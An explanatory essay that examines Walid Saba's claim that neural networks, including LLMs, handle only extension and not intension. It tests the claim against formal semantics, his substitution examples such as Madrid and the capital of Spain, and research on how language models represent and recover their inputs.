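# Walid Saba's claim that neural networks handle extension but not intension

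## Extension, intension and what Saba claims

Walid Saba is a computer scientist who has worked since 1990 on getting machines to understand ordinary language. For several years he has argued that neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, cannot do this. One of his arguments uses a distinction from the philosophy of language. Two expressions can pick out the same thing in different ways. For example, "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" refer to the same man. Philosophers call the thing an expression picks out its extension, and the way the expression picks it out its intension. Saba holds that neural networks handle only extensions, so they must treat two such expressions as interchangeable everywhere. Because much of language depends on the difference, he concludes that neural networks cannot truly understand it. His main target is the large language model (LLM),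 the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Saba's claim combines an argument about how neural networks compute, a view about which answers to certain test questions are right, and a prediction that models will get those questions wrong. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. For instance, a model might fail Saba's questions for a reason unrelated to its architecture, or Saba might be wrong about one of the answers.

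### Sense, reference and possible situations

The distinction goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who in "On Sense and Reference" (1892) separated an expression's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that object. In *Frege on the reference of sentences*, Rodrigues (2024) matches sense to the newer term "intension" and reference to "extension" for names, descriptions and whole sentences. The descriptions "the tutor of Alexander the Great" and "the author of *Nicomachean Ethics*" have the same extension, Aristotle, but different intensions. The extension of a whole sentence is its truth value (true or false), and its intension is the thought it expresses.

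The truth of a sentence often depends only on the extensions of its terms. "The tutor of Alexander the Great was Greek" is true, and it stays true if "the author of *Nicomachean Ethics*" replaces "the tutor of Alexander the Great". But "Mary believes that the tutor of Alexander the Great was Greek" may be true while "Mary believes that the author of *Nicomachean Ethics* was Greek" is false, because Mary may not know that they were the same man. A position in a sentence where such a swap can turn a truth into a falsehood is called an opaque, or intensional, context. Frege's explanation was that words in indirect speech stand for their usual sense instead of their usual reference. In the terms Rodrigues prefers, a sentence contributes a thought in an intensional context and a truth value elsewhere.

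Frege left the notion of sense informal. Rudolf Carnap in the 1940s and Richard Montague around 1970 gave it the form that most semanticists now use, in which an expression's intension is a function from possible situations to extensions. A situation is a way things might be at some time, and for each situation the function returns whatever the expression picks out there.

An example from Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, shows what the definition buys. "2 + 3" and "the number of UN countries with veto power" both have the extension 5. Write I(E) for the intension of an expression E and s for a situation. Then:

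- I("2 + 3")(s) = 5 for every s.
- I("the number of UN countries with veto power")(s) = 5 for the present situation, but 6 for one in which the UN has given a sixth country the veto.

The sentence "It will always be the case that E is 5" is true in a situation s if I(E)(s′) = 5 for every situation s′ that comes after s. This condition holds when E is "2 + 3". It may fail when E is the UN description, whatever the value is today, because later values depend on what the UN does. By contrast, the truth of "E is an odd number" depends only on E's present value, so either expression can replace the other without changing whether the sentence is true. "Always" therefore creates an intensional context without involving anyone's beliefs.

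Saba uses a wider notion of intension. He takes an expression's extension to be its value, and its intension to be the set of all properties that one can ascribe to the object. He compares "2 * (3 + 4)" with "6 + 8". The first has two operators and three operands, while the second has one operator and two operands, so he counts their intensions as different. Under Carnap and Montague's definition, their intensions are the same, because both expressions equal 14 in every possible situation. A context that distinguishes between expressions like these, which always have the same extension, is called hyperintensional. Saba's example also doesn't quite fit his own definition, because the number of operators is a property of the written formula and not of the number 14.

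The difference matters because Saba's arithmetical examples need the wider definition, while the UN example works on either. Under the wider definition, he is asking for sensitivity to how an expression is put together, as well as a grasp of how things might have been or might become.

### From a complaint about data to a claim about architecture

Saba came to this subject from formal semantics. His first publication, with Richard Frost in 1990, described a database interface based on Montague's approach to interpreting language. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Carleton University in 1999, and has spent most of his career in industry, including at AT&T Bell Labs, IBM, the conversational-software company Astound.ai and his own firm, Ontologik. By June 2023, when Lynch (2023) profiled him in *EAI Researcher*, he was a senior research scientist at Northeastern University's Institute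 for Experiential AI. His record in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Walid S. Saba*, last updated in April 2025, lists nothing by him after 2024. The 2024 entries include two papers on symbolic language models, the July paper with the UN example, and some applied work with LLMs, such as a system for summarising health records.

Saba made an early version of the argument in *NL Is Not NLP++*, a post on BLOG@CACM, the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The post most likely predates 2021, because its author note lists him at Astound.ai with over 35 articles, whereas a 2021 essay lists him at Ontologik with over 40. He complained that specialists in language processing had never heard of intensionality or opaque contexts, and he likened them to physicists who had never heard of Newton. (He told much the same story in a companion post, *Let's Not Forget the 'Science' in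 'Computer Science'*.) *NL Is Not NLP++* already contains his favourite example, in which Mary teaches her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16 and someone replaces "16" with "the square root of 256". But he aimed it at "data-only approaches" to language, and he offered no argument about what a neural network can or cannot represent.

That argument appeared in 2021 in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, a runner-up for the first essay prize of the online magazine The Gradient. Intension is the last of the essay's three arguments. The first is about compression. Speakers leave out whatever they can assume their listeners know, so understanding means restoring the missing text, whereas machine learning, according to Saba, is a matter of compressing data.

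Saba's second argument concerns statistics. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase, but changing "small" to "big" makes "it" refer to the trophy. Saba said that the two adjectives occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so the sentences are statistically equivalent even though their meanings are very different. He roughly calculated that a system without a notion of "container" to generalise over would need to see about 40 million variations to learn the pattern. He concluded that "statistics cannot capture (nor even approximate) semantics".

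He then turned to intension. He wrote in The Gradient that all data-driven methods are "purely extensional" because they operate on numerical representations of objects and not on their symbolic and structural properties. He added, without arguing the point, that this is the real reason specially crafted inputs will always be able to fool neural networks. He considered each of the three arguments enough by itself to end the whole enterprise.

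### What he gave up in 2023, and what he kept

Saba's assessment changed after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, Saba (2023) called the new models a theoretical as well as a computational milestone and wrote that their abilities show "not only a mastery of syntax but quite a bit of semantics too". He also declared John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known philosophical argument that a program could manipulate symbols without understanding them, "somewhat irrelevant now". In a footnote, he suggested Searle had missed that syntax and semantics are two sides of one coin, so a system that masters syntax also picks up much of the semantics.

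This is hard to reconcile with his essay of two years earlier. If a statistical model has acquired quite a bit of semantics, then statistics can at least approximate semantics, and the second of his three arguments no longer holds in the form he gave it, though he did not say so. He kept the argument from intension, and his case now depended on it more. Saba still described LLMs as purely extensional models that would "therefore fail" in intensional contexts, which he attributed to the architecture and called "not a function of scale". On this view, more text and more parameters would not help, since neither changes the kind of thing a network computes with.

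Saba's wording became stronger in September of that year. In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) promised to examine contexts in which LLMs "will always fail" to draw the correct inference, "regardless of scale" and whatever the network's design. He repeated "always fail" in the passage on intension and again, preceded by "it would seem", in *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (Saba, 2024). In the abstracts of both papers, however, he wrote "often fail", which describes the models of the day and could stay true of them even if their successors did well. His argument from architecture requires the stronger claim that they always fail, and a single network that handled such contexts reliably would refute it.

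In the July 2024 paper, Saba tested LLMs on six linguistic phenomena, starting with intension, by giving a model a sentence and asking what follows from it. He was less positive about the models than he had been in 2023, and now attributed their understanding to "very superficial inferences" that come from memorising text.

His broadest statement is BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post that takes OpenAI's o1 as the latest release and so dates from September 2024 at the earliest. It ends with five limits of deep neural networks:

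1. They are purely extensional and cannot cope with intensionality.
2. They make no meaningful predictions about data unlike their training data.
3. They can judge whether objects are similar, but not whether they are identical.
4. They cannot reason with quantified symbolic variables, as in a rule that holds for all numbers m and n.
5. They scatter a computation over tiny features that mean nothing on their own, so nobody can explain the result.

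Intension has moved from third place in 2021 to first. Saba explained in BLOG@CACM that he writes "never" because the limits are "not a function of scale or the specifics of the model", nor of the training data. He also drew a testable prediction about behaviour from the first limit: for a deep network, two values that refer to the same object are *always* interchangeable.

Saba's record is some reason to insist on the test. In 2021 he was just as categorical about statistics and semantics, and that verdict lasted about two years. His argument from intension has different premises and may still be sound, but in both cases he infers what no network could ever do from a general description of what networks are.

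### The symbolic alternative

Saba does not want to go back to older symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote down the rules of language and the structure of the world by hand. He thinks that work failed because it worked from the top down, and nobody has general principles of language and thought to start from. "Anybody doing top-down is playing God," he told Lynch. LLMs succeeded because they work from the bottom up, recovering the regularities of language from how people use it. He proposes keeping that strategy but storing the results as symbols instead of numerical weights.

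The procedure in Saba's first paper of 2023 starts by checking, for each property and concept, whether it makes sense to apply the property to the concept. For example, "delicious apple" makes sense but "delicious Thursday" does not. This gives a set of concepts for each property, and the way the sets nest gives a hierarchy. "Heavy" applies to cars and to physical things in general, for instance, so a car must be a kind of physical thing. A further step rewrites descriptions using a few basic relations, so that "Mary is wise" becomes "Mary has the property wisdom" and "Carlos is ill" becomes "Carlos is in the state illness".

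The meaning of a word is then a collection of weighted lists, one for each relation. Under "has the property", the entry for "book" might contain popularity with weight 0.75 and controversy with weight 0.73, and the entry for "publication" might contain the same two properties with weights 0.72 and 0.71. To compare the words, we subtract each difference in weight from 1, which gives 0.97 and 0.98, and take the average, 0.975. Unlike the numbers inside a neural network, every entry has a label that a person can read. Saba filled the lists by asking GPT-4 for plausible words to fill a gap in a sentence, and he remarked on the irony of using it.

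Saba works through none of the intensional examples in the three papers that set out his method. The example he works through in 2023 is a waiter's remark that "the loud omelet wants a beer". Wanting requires a person, an omelet is not a person, and the most prominent relation between people and omelets is eating, so the system interprets the phrase as "the loud person eating the omelet". This is metonymy, the use of one thing to refer to another connected with it, and it has no bearing on whether one description of a thing can replace another. For the other hard problems of semantics, Saba refers readers to his 2020 article. In the May 2024 paper, he calls the use of the hierarchy in reasoning "beyond the scope" and describes the work as at an early stage. The paper's introduction says that the symbolic word lists outperform ordinary ones on a standard test of word similarity, but Saba gives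 no scores and says only that experiments are under way.

A symbolic system has one advantage here: it can store "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as a structured expression, separate from "Aristotle", even after recording that they are the same man. But it also needs a rule for when the identity allows one expression to replace the other, and Saba's published scheme has none. One of the scheme's basic relations is identity, which Saba illustrates with Billy the Kid and William H. Boney, a pair he later used to show an LLM making a mistake. The scheme also has no way to represent possible situations or later times, which the UN example needs. Montague's semantics has both the situations and the rules, but Saba now counts Montague among the theorists who worked from the top down.

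## 16 and the square root of 256: the argument from how networks compute

Suppose Mary is teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. The square root of 256 is 16, but it does not follow that Mary is teaching him that 7 + 9 = SQRT(256), because he may never have heard of square roots.

In September 2023, Saba put this case to a model that he labels only "LLM". He asked whether, since SQRT(256) = 16, he could replace one with the other in "I saw Mary teaching her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16". The model answered yes and said the statement "would still be accurate". Saba counted this as a clear mistake, because the substitution turned a true report of what someone saw into a false one. He printed a single answer and did not give the model's version or say how many times he asked, so the example shows that a model of that year could make this mistake, but not how often.

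Saba's verdict is right on the ordinary reading of the sentence, but his explanation is less convincing. He says that 16 and SQRT(256) are equal in value but otherwise "two different objects", and in *NL Is Not NLP++* he even wrote that "SQRT(256) = 16 is not always true". The equation is always true, whoever is thinking about it, but it doesn't justify inferring one report about Mary from another.

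This case is harder than the UN example because "16" and "SQRT(256)" have the same intension under the standard definition, as do "2 * (3 + 4)" and "6 + 8". The two equations are both true in every possible situation, so they also have the same intension. If the truth of "Mary is teaching her brother that p" depended only on the intension of p, the swap would preserve it, and Mary would be teaching her brother every truth of arithmetic at once. The case is therefore hyperintensional, and the semantics of Carnap and Montague gives the same wrong answer as the LLM. A common repair is to include the way a sentence's parts fit together in its meaning, which is close to Saba's broader notion of intension.

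### Numbers and values

From cases like this one, Saba argues to a limit on all neural networks. His 2021 essay and his 2023 paper together supply the following argument:

1. A neural network operates only on numbers, whether single numbers, lists (vectors) or grids (matrices).
2. Numbers carry only the value of an expression and none of its other attributes.
3. So a network must treat co-referring expressions as interchangeable.
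4. In opaque contexts, co-referring expressions are not interchangeable.
5. So networks must fail in opaque contexts.

The argument is valid, the first premise is true, and the fourth follows from the meaning of "opaque". The problem is in the second premise, where the word "value" shifts its meaning. It can mean the number an expression stands for or any number a machine stores. The value of "SQRT(256)" in the first sense is 16. The numbers a network uses to represent "SQRT(256)" are values only in the second sense, and they can encode how the expression is built.

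An invented illustration makes the point (no real network stores things so tidily). Represent each expression by two numbers, its value and its count of operators:

- "16" becomes (16, 0).
- "SQRT(256)" becomes (16, 1).

A system can represent expressions as numbers without being extensional. For "E is an even number", where either expression will do, a later part of the system can read out the first number, which is 16 for both. Another part can read out the second number, which is 0 for "16" and 1 for "the square root of 256". A rule that allows a swap in Mary's lesson only if both numbers match would therefore block swapping these two expressions. Two numbers will not distinguish every pair, since "4 squared" would also be encoded as (16, 1), but a third number could identify the operator, and so on.

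Ordinary computers also store expressions as numbers. In the standard character code, "16" is stored as 49, 54 and "SQRT(256)" as 83, 81, 82, 84, 40, 50, 53, 54, 41. Saba's symbolic alternative would run on such a machine, so if numbers could represent only the values of expressions, his system would be purely extensional too.

An LLM also starts from expressions and not from the things they refer to. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first maps each token to an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers adjust to the context. "16" and "SQRT(256)" therefore enter the model as different sequences, and the input doesn't include the fact that they are equal. The model has to calculate this or have learned it. On Saba's account, by contrast, a network starts with their equality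 and can never recover the difference between them.

Saba could reply that the problem is the operations a network uses. A symbolic program applies rules to the structure of an expression, whereas a network only multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, and the structure might be lost in the process. This argument is better than the one about numbers, and he supports it in two ways.

### Whether the parts survive the computation

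Saba first argues that nobody can run a network's computation backwards to recover its parts. In a post on explainable AI for Communications of the ACM, he considers a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0.87. He concludes that the parts are lost once the network has combined them, and he calls recovering them "undecidable". Following a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, he adds that semantics requires a way to recover the parts.

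The difficulty here is that one equation has too many unknowns. "Undecidable" is the wrong word for this, since it describes problems that no algorithm can solve. In a trained network the weights are fixed, and a layer has many neurons. If one neuron computes x₁ + x₂ = 0.87 and another computes x₁ − x₂ = 0.13, then x₁ must be 0.50 and x₂ must be 0.37. Addition can't be reversed from the result alone in a symbolic system either, since 16 could have come from 7 + 9 or from 10 + 6. The original numbers can be recovered because the system has kept the expression.

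So the real question is whether a whole network keeps enough to identify its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that it almost always does, for the kind of transformer behind most LLMs. Write r(s) for the list of numbers that the model has computed by the last token of a text s. If the model starts from random weights and then undergoes ordinary training, then with probability one

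s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′).

The proof uses the squared distance between r(s) and r(s′) as a function of the weights. This function is very smooth, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct one setting of the weights for which r(s) and r(s′) differ. They then prove that training cannot move the weights onto the thin set.

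They also looked for exceptions among 100,000 texts, which make about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same final state in any model they tried. Finally, they recovered the input itself with an algorithm that goes through the text position by position, trying tokens until one produces the recorded state. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) accepts the proof for GPT-2 and treats the remaining difficulty as how to compute the input efficiently.

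The sentence about Mary with "16" and the one with "SQRT(256)" leave a transformer in different states, and we can work out from the states at every position which sentence went in. This refutes the claim that the parts are gone. But the states aren't the readable record of each step that Saba wants for explanation. Nor does the difference between them show that the model uses it, since it could be tiny and have no effect on the answer.

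*Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for a network to store structure in a form it can use. Each part of an expression gets one vector for what it is (the filler) and another for where it belongs (the role). To bind filler f to role r, the network multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid with fᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. It then adds the grids to represent the whole expression. For "SQRT(256)", if the operator role is (1, 0) and the argument role is (0, 1), the first column of the sum is the vector for "SQRT" and the second is the vector for "256", so the addition preserves both parts.

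Some networks learn something close to this scheme without being designed to. Smolensky and colleagues report on a standard network that learned to turn simple English commands into sequences of movements. Its internal code for a command closely matched a sum of fillers bound to roles. When researchers subtracted the vector for "twice" from the code for "jump twice" and added the vector for "thrice", the network produced three jumps. However, the language was small and artificial, with plenty of training examples, and Smolensky and colleagues thought that ordinary transformers had this kind of structure only in a limited form. Each layer of a transformer computes which words bear on which, but it does not pass that pattern to the next layer as something to compute with.

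### Whether models use what they store

Millière and Buckner hold that a state inside a model represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature and the model relies on that information. Researchers can test the first condition by training a simple classifier to read the feature off the model's internal numbers. They can test the second by changing those numbers and seeing whether the output changes to match. The proof about distinct states establishes only a weak version of the first condition. The "jump thrice" experiment establishes both, but in a toy network. Millière and Buckner report in their survey that researchers have found a mechanism in actual language models that links entities to their attributes by adding the same "binding ID" vector to both.

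In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with numerical distance, on a scale that compresses large numbers, and with edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one numeral into the other. For example, 100 and 200 are one change apart. Numerical distance alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and adding edit distance raised this to 73%.

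A purely extensional system would not use edit distance, because digits are a property of the numeral, not the number. The models' ratings also changed with context. Edit distance alone accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings when the prompt presented the numerals as strings of text, compared with 16% when it presented them as integers. Marjieh and colleagues also had models choose which of two concentrations was closer to a target. With a target of 331, 357 is closer in value than 231, but 231 differs in only one digit. They found that sensitivity to digits could lead models to the wrong choice. This is the reverse of the error that Saba predicts, because form influenced the models' choices where only value mattered.

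Each of these numerals stands for a different number, so the experiment does not show whether a model would keep "16" and "SQRT(256)" apart in a report about Mary. But it is evidence against the general premise that networks discard everything but value.

### Similarity without identity

Saba's second support comes from the philosopher Jesse Lopes. In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) argues that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify images, can register that things are similar but can never arrive at a concept. He reasons that a concept must have the same content every time it occurs, or it could not take part in logical reasoning.

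On this account, a CNN forms categories by keeping what similar images share and dropping the rest. But things are similar only in some respect. A red triangle is like a red square in colour and like a green triangle in shape, so we need to explain what picks out the relevant respect. If similarity to earlier images picks it out, we can ask in what respect those images were similar, and so on without end. If redness or triangularity itself picks it out, the explanation assumes the concept it was meant to explain. Lopes takes both parts of this argument from Edmund Husserl and Jerry Fodor.

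In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published by Communications of the ACM, Saba says that Lopes's argument applies to all deep neural networks, and he infers that LLMs lack any notion of object identity. But Lopes ties the argument to one component of CNNs, the pooling units that replace nearby outputs with a summary. Lopes also thinks the problem can be solved if statistical learning triggers the symbols of a separate, language-like system. Moreover, an LLM starts with tokens from a fixed list rather than a continuous image, and every occurrence of a token starts from the same embedding. The LLM therefore doesn't need to discover by similarity that two occurrences of "16" are the same token, though the argument might still apply to concepts such as "triangle" that form in the later layers.

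The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued around 2000 that neural networks cannot learn the relation "same" in a way that extends to new items. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, tested this by training networks on pairs of the form (a, a) and (a, b), then giving them pairs made entirely of items that had never appeared in training. The networks succeeded when each item was represented by a random vector or one learned from another task. They failed, as Marcus had said, when each dimension of the vector stood for one particular object or property. In that format, a new object can switch on an input that was off throughout training, so the network has learned nothing about that input.

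Geiger and colleagues gave every object its own vector in advance. Lopes could fairly object that this assumes the individual objects whose origin he wants explained. The result still shows that a network without built-in symbols can learn to tell whether two objects are the same or different, and in text, the tokens provide the individual items.

Even if Lopes is right about all networks, his conclusion is hard to reconcile with Saba's. Saba's argument requires that networks detect nothing about two expressions except whether they have the same value, but Lopes denies that networks can represent sameness. A system that registers only degrees of similarity would rate "16" and "SQRT(256)" as more or less alike. It would have no basis for treating them as always interchangeable, because it could not register that they stand for the same number.

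A similar problem affects Saba's remark that pure extensionality is the real reason why adversarial attacks work. In such an attack, someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the network confidently gives it a different label. The picture still shows the same thing, so a system that responded only to what it shows would keep the same label. The network's label changes with the details of how the thing appears.

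### The opposite diagnosis

Few people seem to have answered Saba's argument from intension directly. Bill Benzon's post on his blog New Savanna, *An interesting formal argument on why machine learning will never be able* (2021), discusses the 2021 essay but does not mention intension. Benzon was sympathetic to the essay's argument about compression, though he thought that one text might contain what another leaves out. The published outline of Saba's interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *#68 DR. WALID SABA 2.0* (2022), lists topics such as symbolic logic and whether statistical learning works, but not intension.

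The closest thing to a reply comes from a separate debate about whether an LLM's words mean anything. Many sceptics in that debate argue that because LLMs learn from text alone, they can learn how expressions relate to one another, but nothing connects those expressions to the world. This is nearly the reverse of Saba's diagnosis, since a purely extensional system would have the things that expressions refer to but not the relations among the expressions.

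Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill accepted the first half of this picture in 2022 and argued that it was enough for meaning. As Millière and Buckner summarise their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, is meaningful although no such machines exist. Text contains a lot of evidence about these roles, so a model can learn them without contact with the world. Millière and Buckner object that it is unclear whether statistical patterns among words amount to inferential roles or only imitate them. Ned Block, an early proponent of this approach, also required concepts to link perception to action, and it is not obvious that a text-only model's concepts do this.

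Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question the second half. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The word refers to Peano because of the name's history in Luke's community. The text that an LLM learns from has the same history, so the model's words may refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether an LLM counts as a member of a linguistic community. They see less difficulty with inference, since language models learn connections between words.

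Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that LLMs have both. He points out that researchers can match the words of two languages by comparing the geometry of their embeddings, without any bilingual examples. He reasons that this would not work if models had learned only relations within each language. The result shows that the two sets of embeddings have similar shapes, but not that either is connected to the world. Søgaard allows for this by calling the reference "weak", meaning that it is reference to some representation of the world.

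Søgaard sorts the earlier literature into five positions. One denies LLMs any semantics, and the other four grant them the relations among expressions, with or without reference. None grants them reference without those relations, as "purely extensional" would require. Mary's lesson depends mainly on such relations. To reject the swap, a model needs to connect "SQRT(256)" with square roots, connect square roots with later years of school, and treat a report of a lesson as depending on what the teacher taught. All of this is in the kind of text that LLMs learn from, whether or not "16" refers to a number when they use it.

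## Madrid and the capital of Spain: tests with two descriptions of one thing

Most of Saba's substitution tests use names and descriptions instead of arithmetic, and they fit standard semantics better than 16 and SQRT(256) do. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same city today, but Spain could move its capital, so the two expressions have different intensions even under Carnap and Montague's definition.

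In September 2023, Saba told a model that Madrid is the capital of Spain and asked whether he could replace one expression with the other in "John thinks Madrid was not always the capital of Spain". The model, which he again labels only "LLM", answered yes and gave the new sentence as "John thinks Madrid was not always Madrid". Saba called this kind of conclusion absurd because the two expressions have different "cognitive content", in his words. He did not mention that the answer was also inconsistent, since it stated that he could replace "Madrid" with "the capital of Spain" but then made the opposite swap.

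He reports similar results elsewhere:

- In an earlier paper of 2023, Saba describes GPT-4 replacing "Aristotle" with "the tutor of Alexander the Great" and concluding that perhaps the tutor of Alexander was not the tutor of Alexander.
- In the same paper, Mary has said that she wants to visit Paris. Saba rejects the inference that she has said she wants to visit the most populous city in France.
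- In July 2024, Saba gives a case in which Mary has told her friends something about Madrid. He faults "the LLM" for treating this as telling them something about the capital of Spain.
- In the post on BLOG@CACM, John wants to know where the ancient capital of Portugal is. Saba says it does not follow that John wants to know where Guimarães is, although Guimarães is that ancient capital. He attributes the mistake to LLMs in general.

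In May 2024, Saba repeated the first Madrid question with Maria in place of John and wrote that every LLM he tested approved swapping the descriptions. He named GPT-4 and Llama 3 as the best performers but did not identify the other models.

As with SQRT(256), Saba prints one exchange for each case or summarises the result in a sentence. He doesn't say how many trials he ran or report how people answer the same questions. He also includes no control questions, which would use a sentence such as "John lives in Madrid", where replacing "Madrid" with "the capital of Spain" doesn't change whether the sentence is true. Without controls, a program that always printed "no" would pass all these tests, because "no" is always the answer Saba counts as correct. In the first 2023 paper, Saba says that anyone can reproduce the failures, but notes that the same prompt may produce slightly different results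 because of added randomness.

The wording of the Madrid question also favors a "yes". It states the equation first and then asks "can I replace one for the other", which a model could take as a request to edit the sentence. A clearer test would ask whether the second sentence must be true if the first is.

### Two readings of a report

A description in a report often has two readings. In *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2023) illustrate them with the sentence "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German". On the de dicto reading, "the pope" means whoever was pope in 2010, which was Benedict, so the sentence is true. On the de re reading, it means the pope at the time of speaking, which was Francis when they wrote, so the sentence is false.

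Reports of what people think have the same two readings. Let s be the actual situation, and let s′ be any situation that fits everything John thinks. As before, I(E) is the intension of E. Then "John thinks the capital of Spain is beautiful" is true

- de dicto if, in every s′, the city I("the capital of Spain")(s′) is beautiful.
- de re if, in every s′, the city I("the capital of Spain")(s) is beautiful.

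On the de re reading, the description contributes only its actual extension, Madrid, so replacing it with another expression for Madrid can't make a true sentence false. The swap can do that only on the de dicto reading. Saba's July 2024 paper lists "de re / de dicto" among the tests he still had to do, but several verdicts in his existing tests already depend on the distinction.

In the clearest example, Saba writes that Mary "did not tell her friends anything about the Capital of Spain", and suggests that she may not know Madrid is the capital. But if she told them that Madrid has good museums, she told them something about the capital, whether or not she knows it. The model was right on this de re reading, which is the natural one for "something about". Even on the de dicto reading, Saba has shown only that the report about the capital does not follow from the report about Madrid, not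 that it is false. He makes a similar mistake about John, who likes films about Billy the Kid. Saba denies that this means John loves films about William H. Boney, because John may not know that they are the same man, but John's knowledge does not affect whom the films are about.

The sentence about Alexander's tutor is a contradiction only if both descriptions are de dicto. If the first is de re, the sentence means that the man who in fact taught Alexander may not have done so. "Perhaps" makes this reading awkward, because a speaker who calls someone the tutor seems to have accepted that he was. The sentence becomes natural and true if "might not have been" replaces "perhaps was not", since Aristotle could have turned the job down.

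A report of Mary's wish to visit Paris also has both readings. If a travel agent tells a colleague that Mary said she wants to visit the most populous city in France, the report is true if the description is his own and false if it is meant to be Mary's. Saba later gave two reasons against this kind of substitution: someone may not know that Paris is the most populous city, and another city could overtake it. Only the first reason is relevant to what Mary has said, while the second matters for sentences containing "always".

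Saba is right about Guimarães, and he is careful to claim only that the conclusion does not follow. People usually have no particular city in mind when they ask where the ancient capital is, so the de re reading is hard to get, and John may even know where Guimarães is.

He is also right about the first Madrid sentence, though not for the reason he gives. In "Madrid was not always the capital of Spain", the description names a role that Madrid has had for only part of its history. Replacing the description with "Madrid" makes a true sentence false even without "John thinks", so "cognitive content" is not needed to explain the failure. If the model had made the swap it described, it would have produced "John thinks the capital of Spain was not always the capital of Spain". This has a sensible de re reading, on which John thinks of the city that is now the capital that it was not always the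 capital.

One case tests factual knowledge rather than intension. In May 2024, Saba wrote that models had also treated "Socrates" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as replaceable "since they are extensionally equal". But Alexander's tutor was Aristotle, so the two phrases refer to different people. Swapping them would make even an ordinary sentence such as "Socrates drank hemlock" false, so a model that accepts the swap has made a factual mistake.

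### GPT-4 and the time of a description

Schouten and colleagues tested whether models could find the correct reading when the facts allowed only one. They built their questions from Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts held. In one example, the model is given the facts that Lars Lervik belonged to the Telemark Battalion from 2010 to 2013 and to Brigade Nord from 2018 to 2020, that military units do not change size class, and that the date is June 2019. It then has to interpret the claim that Lervik's military unit was a brigade in March 2010. The de dicto reading is false, because his unit in March 2010 was a battalion. The de re reading is correct, because Brigade Nord, his unit in 2019, was already a brigade in 2010.

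The models chose between two paraphrases, one for each reading, on 500 instances, so guessing would get 50% of each kind right. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got every de dicto case right but only 20% of the de re cases. When it reasoned step by step first, it got 99% of the de dicto cases and 67% of the de re cases.

GPT-4 tended to evaluate the description at the earlier time even when it should not have. In one explanation, it rejected the de re reading because the official had not yet taken office by the date in the sentence, although that reading doesn't require her to have been in office then. A purely extensional system should have the opposite bias. It would replace "Lervik's military unit" with its present value, Brigade Nord, and so always produce the de re reading.

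The perfect de dicto score partly reflects this bias, since GPT-4 chose the de dicto paraphrase about 90% of the time when answering immediately. The experiment also concerns time rather than belief, and the model did not have to generate the two readings itself. But Saba's Madrid sentence and his UN example depend on time, and a model that could only use present values would not have produced these results.

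### What a learner can get from text

Saba blames the architecture for the failures he reports, but the cause might instead be learning from text alone. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a learner could work out if it could check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. These checks stand in for the clues in real text, such as a line of code asserting that x equals 3, or the sentence "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". The learner must represent each expression so that a second program can tell, from the representations alone, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

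They call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. They proved that the learner can always succeed with such a language. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks each against the target expression and records the position of the first match. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their recorded positions are the same.

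Merrill and colleagues then constructed a family of languages for which no learner can succeed. Each language has a secret limit m, which may be infinite, and its programs test whether a number n is less than m. Suppose that m is infinite and the largest n the learner checks is 1,000. Every test comes out true, as it would if m were 1,001. The learner would therefore produce the same representations for both languages, although they give different results for every n from 1,001 upwards.

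This result covers every computer program that learns in this way, including symbolic ones, so it does not favour Saba's alternative. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely. The values in their main model depend only on the surrounding text, not on how the world might be, so the proof is not about intension in the standard sense.

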